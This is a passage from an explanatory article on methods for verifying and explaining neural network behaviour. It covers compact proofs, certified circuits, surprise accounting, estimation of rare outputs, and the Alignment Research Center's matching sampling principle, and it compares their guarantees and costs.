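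### Errors with no pattern

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small effects that follow no pattern anyone can describe. Ten thousand errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 100. But without a reason why they should cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, and later layers can multiply that total. The attention calculation in the Max-of-K models multiplies several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each with a simple approximation. The individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

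They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up. If so, a network could have a short account that is nearly right but none that is exactly right. An exact account would need so much detail that it would be hardly shorter than the weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. The centre, a nonprofit that funded the Max-of-K work, points out that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate that a tenth of them are 0, but not a proof.

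### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

For small networks, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead guarantees that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a particular photograph.

Software for verifying neural networks normally checks a claim about one network, so the researchers joined the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. In the copy, everything outside the circuit has a constant value. The software then tries to prove that the two sets of output scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance throughout the region. Another version lets the values outside the circuit vary over everything the full network could produce in the region, which tests a continuous range of ablations instead of a few samples.

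The search starts with the full network and deletes components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. The researchers compared it with the same search using sampled inputs. All the certified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and the table shows what share of the sampled circuits did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
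|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

Both searches deleted whatever they could, so the difference came from the test and not from the preference for small circuits. Certified circuits needed only 2 to 26 per cent more components than ordinary ones. A stricter test doesn't always lead to a longer explanation. When the researchers varied the ablations instead of the inputs, the certified digit circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20 in the ordinary ones.

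These are small networks from the standard benchmarks for verification software, and the paper acknowledges that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The regions are also small, so an image altered by a trigger such as a sticker on a traffic sign would usually fall outside them.

The paper illustrates its four kinds of minimality with six components joined by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's inputs are x₁ and x₂. Component 1 computes x₂, components 2 and 3 both compute x₁, components 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. Each pair of duplicates cancels out, so the network outputs x₂.

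| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a working circuit | Components in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 |

Deleting components one at a time can get stuck at a circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3. Removing component 2 or component 3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves component 1, which works by itself. This cannot happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The paper proves that certain tests, which cover a region of inputs and a region of ablations together, have this property, so one pass of deletion ends with a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller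 working circuit. The researchers find the smallest circuit under such a test by looking for groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. The smallest set that includes at least one member of each group is the smallest circuit.

All four circuits in the example are right on every input because they had to be to pass the test. If a test doesn't detect a rare computation, no kind of minimality guarantees that a circuit will keep it.

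### Counting what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center proposes using heuristic explanations instead of proofs. Researchers assume that anything still unexplained has no structure, and they revise the explanation if someone finds structure there. For the Max-of-K model, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but without a guarantee.

To compare such explanations, the centre uses surprise accounting:

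total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits needed to state the facts it points out. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the observed behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only those facts. The centre's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

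| Facts pointed out | Explanation (bits) | Behaviour given the explanation (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the arrangement of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the arrangement of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE carries 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. The remaining facts show that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, and the circuit's output is too.

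Surprise accounting resembles a two-part code, but it requires an explanation to derive the behaviour from the circuit's structure. A two-part code for the 256 outputs would be "always TRUE", which is far shorter than 23 bits and doesn't mention the gates.

That requirement can help with inputs nobody has tried. Suppose someone had run only 100 of the 256 inputs. The totals would be 100 bits with no explanation, 42.5 with the OR gate alone and still 23 with the full explanation. The full explanation would have the lowest total, and it also gives the outputs for the other 156 inputs. If one gate had broken the pattern and made a few untested inputs come out FALSE, a researcher could have noticed the gate without running any of those inputs.

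When a network has memorised facts, a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total score. The score therefore allows for networks that have no short explanation. But a person found the patterns in this example by looking at a small diagram, and the centre was still designing algorithms to find such patterns in neural networks.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

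A reviewer may be satisfied with a good estimate of how often a network does something bad. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true frequencies using about 4.3 billion runs of the model, but allowed each method only 65,536.

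Importance sampling samples input tokens more often if they make the rare output more likely, then corrects for how improbable those inputs were. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each of the model's final activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate than the other method, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. One can still estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. That estimate would be right for random inputs, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker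 who already knew the input.

The comparison also made methods that returned zero look better than they were, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true frequencies, which a real auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs, and QLD's estimates were too high.

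Their own method moves towards the rare output in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output and generates more like them. A probability of one in a billion could then be estimated as the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, one for each stage. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, they did better than QLD's on two of the models and about equally well on the third. They did worse when underestimates counted for much more. A safety reviewer might reasonably prefer QLD, since a false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed failure.

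All these experiments involve a single output token and inputs whose tokens are independent, which is far simpler than the behaviour of a deployed model.

### Explanations as a way to beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) judges an explanation of a network by how accurately an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average outputs. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that makes these estimates at least as accurate as sampling could in the same computing time. The estimates have to be accurate over many randomly chosen versions of the question, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

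For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the overall probability, 10⁻¹⁸, from about three million samples, while estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸.

The algorithm has to be mechanistic, which the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The centre has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but a hundred tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic approach would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the rest as 0 until someone found a structural reason to change the estimate. An explanation therefore does not score higher just because ordinary inputs happen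 to look alike.

The centre expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. This is a drawback of the approach, because readability is one of the main reasons for wanting a short explanation.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that the idea works for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, when their weights are random. The method calculates how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. In one test, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one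 in 5,695.

Trained networks are much harder because the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and training gives the weights structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the centre does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure. It proposes recording the structure during training, because someone could in principle scramble the finished weights so that inspecting them reveals nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. The director also writes that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works and use that to predict how often it solves simple mathematics problems.

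### Guarantees, costs and length

| Method | What it establishes | Cost in the examples | Length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with no failures found | Failures rarer than 3/n, with 95% confidence | n runs | Any |
| Compact proof | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | 34 million operations for a guarantee of 95.3% | Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees |
| Certified circuit | Agreement throughout a small region | 3 to 50 minutes per circuit | 2 to 26% more components than sampled circuits |
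| Surprise accounting | Which known explanation accounts best for the behaviour | Manual analysis of one small circuit | 23 bits |
| Low-probability estimation | An estimate of how often an output occurs | 65,536 runs per output | No readable explanation |

Compact proofs and certified circuits are the strongest methods where they are feasible, because they cover inputs that nobody has run. Neither has worked on a model close to the size of current language models. Estimation may work on larger models, but an estimate can be wrong without warning. Sampling is the only one of these methods that researchers can use on a large model today with a known error rate, but it takes a lot of compute when the computation occurs on fewer than about one in a million inputs.

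Researchers using any method can take the simpler step of publishing the residual along with the explanation. For the Boolean network used earlier, they would report that "a differs from b" matches the network on 1,020 of 1,024 inputs, that it fails on the four where the other eight bits are all 1, and that every input was tested.

For a language-model circuit, a report could give the highest percentiles of the divergence and its maximum, print the worst prompts with the model's and the circuit's answers, and describe where the prompts came from. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed the trouble with kisses and necklaces by looking at the worst cases, and they point out that the circuit might do even worse on objects outside their data set. They suggest using worst-case scores during the search, so that it keeps components that matter on only a few prompts. VPD already uses worst-case scores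 for removals, but not for inputs.

A list of worst inputs can include only inputs that somebody tried. A circuit that passes on 1,000 random prompts could still fail on 0.3 per cent of prompts from the same template, and the test puts no limit on its failure rate for other kinds of text. Readers can work this out if they know the number and range of prompts tested.
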